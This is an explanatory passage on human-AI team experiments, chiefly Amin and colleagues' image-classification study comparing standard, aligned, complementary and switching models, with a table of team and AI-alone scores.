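In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, sending whole cases to people beat delegating every case to a stronger AI, though the estimated advantage almost disappeared with a newer model.

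### Switching between two AI models

Amin and colleagues' system switches between an *aligned* model, trained to agree with confident people, and a *complementary* model, trained to be accurate where people are unsure. The system has no measure of a person's confidence, so it shows the answer of whichever model is more confident. The image task used five categories of everyday objects, which people usually recognise, and five dog breeds, which they often confuse. The simulated people scored 65.1% alone.

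| AI that people worked with | AI-alone score | Team score | Gain over AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.9% | 69.1% | −0.7 |
| Aligned only | 61.7% | 60.7% | −1.0 |
| Complementary only | 61.0% | 70.0% | +9.0 |
| One model trained for the team score | 65.0% | 70.9% | +5.9 |
| Switching between two models | 82.6% | 75.1% | −7.5 |

Switching produced the best team score, six percentage points above the team with the standard AI. It also produced by far the strongest AI, which scored 7.5 points higher alone than the team did. Ranking teams by their gain over their AI alone would put this team last and the team with the weakest AI first.

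Amin and colleagues stopped training each model once it reached roughly human accuracy, "to preserve room for human contribution". The combined system exceeded that accuracy because each model was good at a different kind of picture. If the simulated people had accepted all of its answers, they would have scored 82.6%, higher than any team in the experiment.
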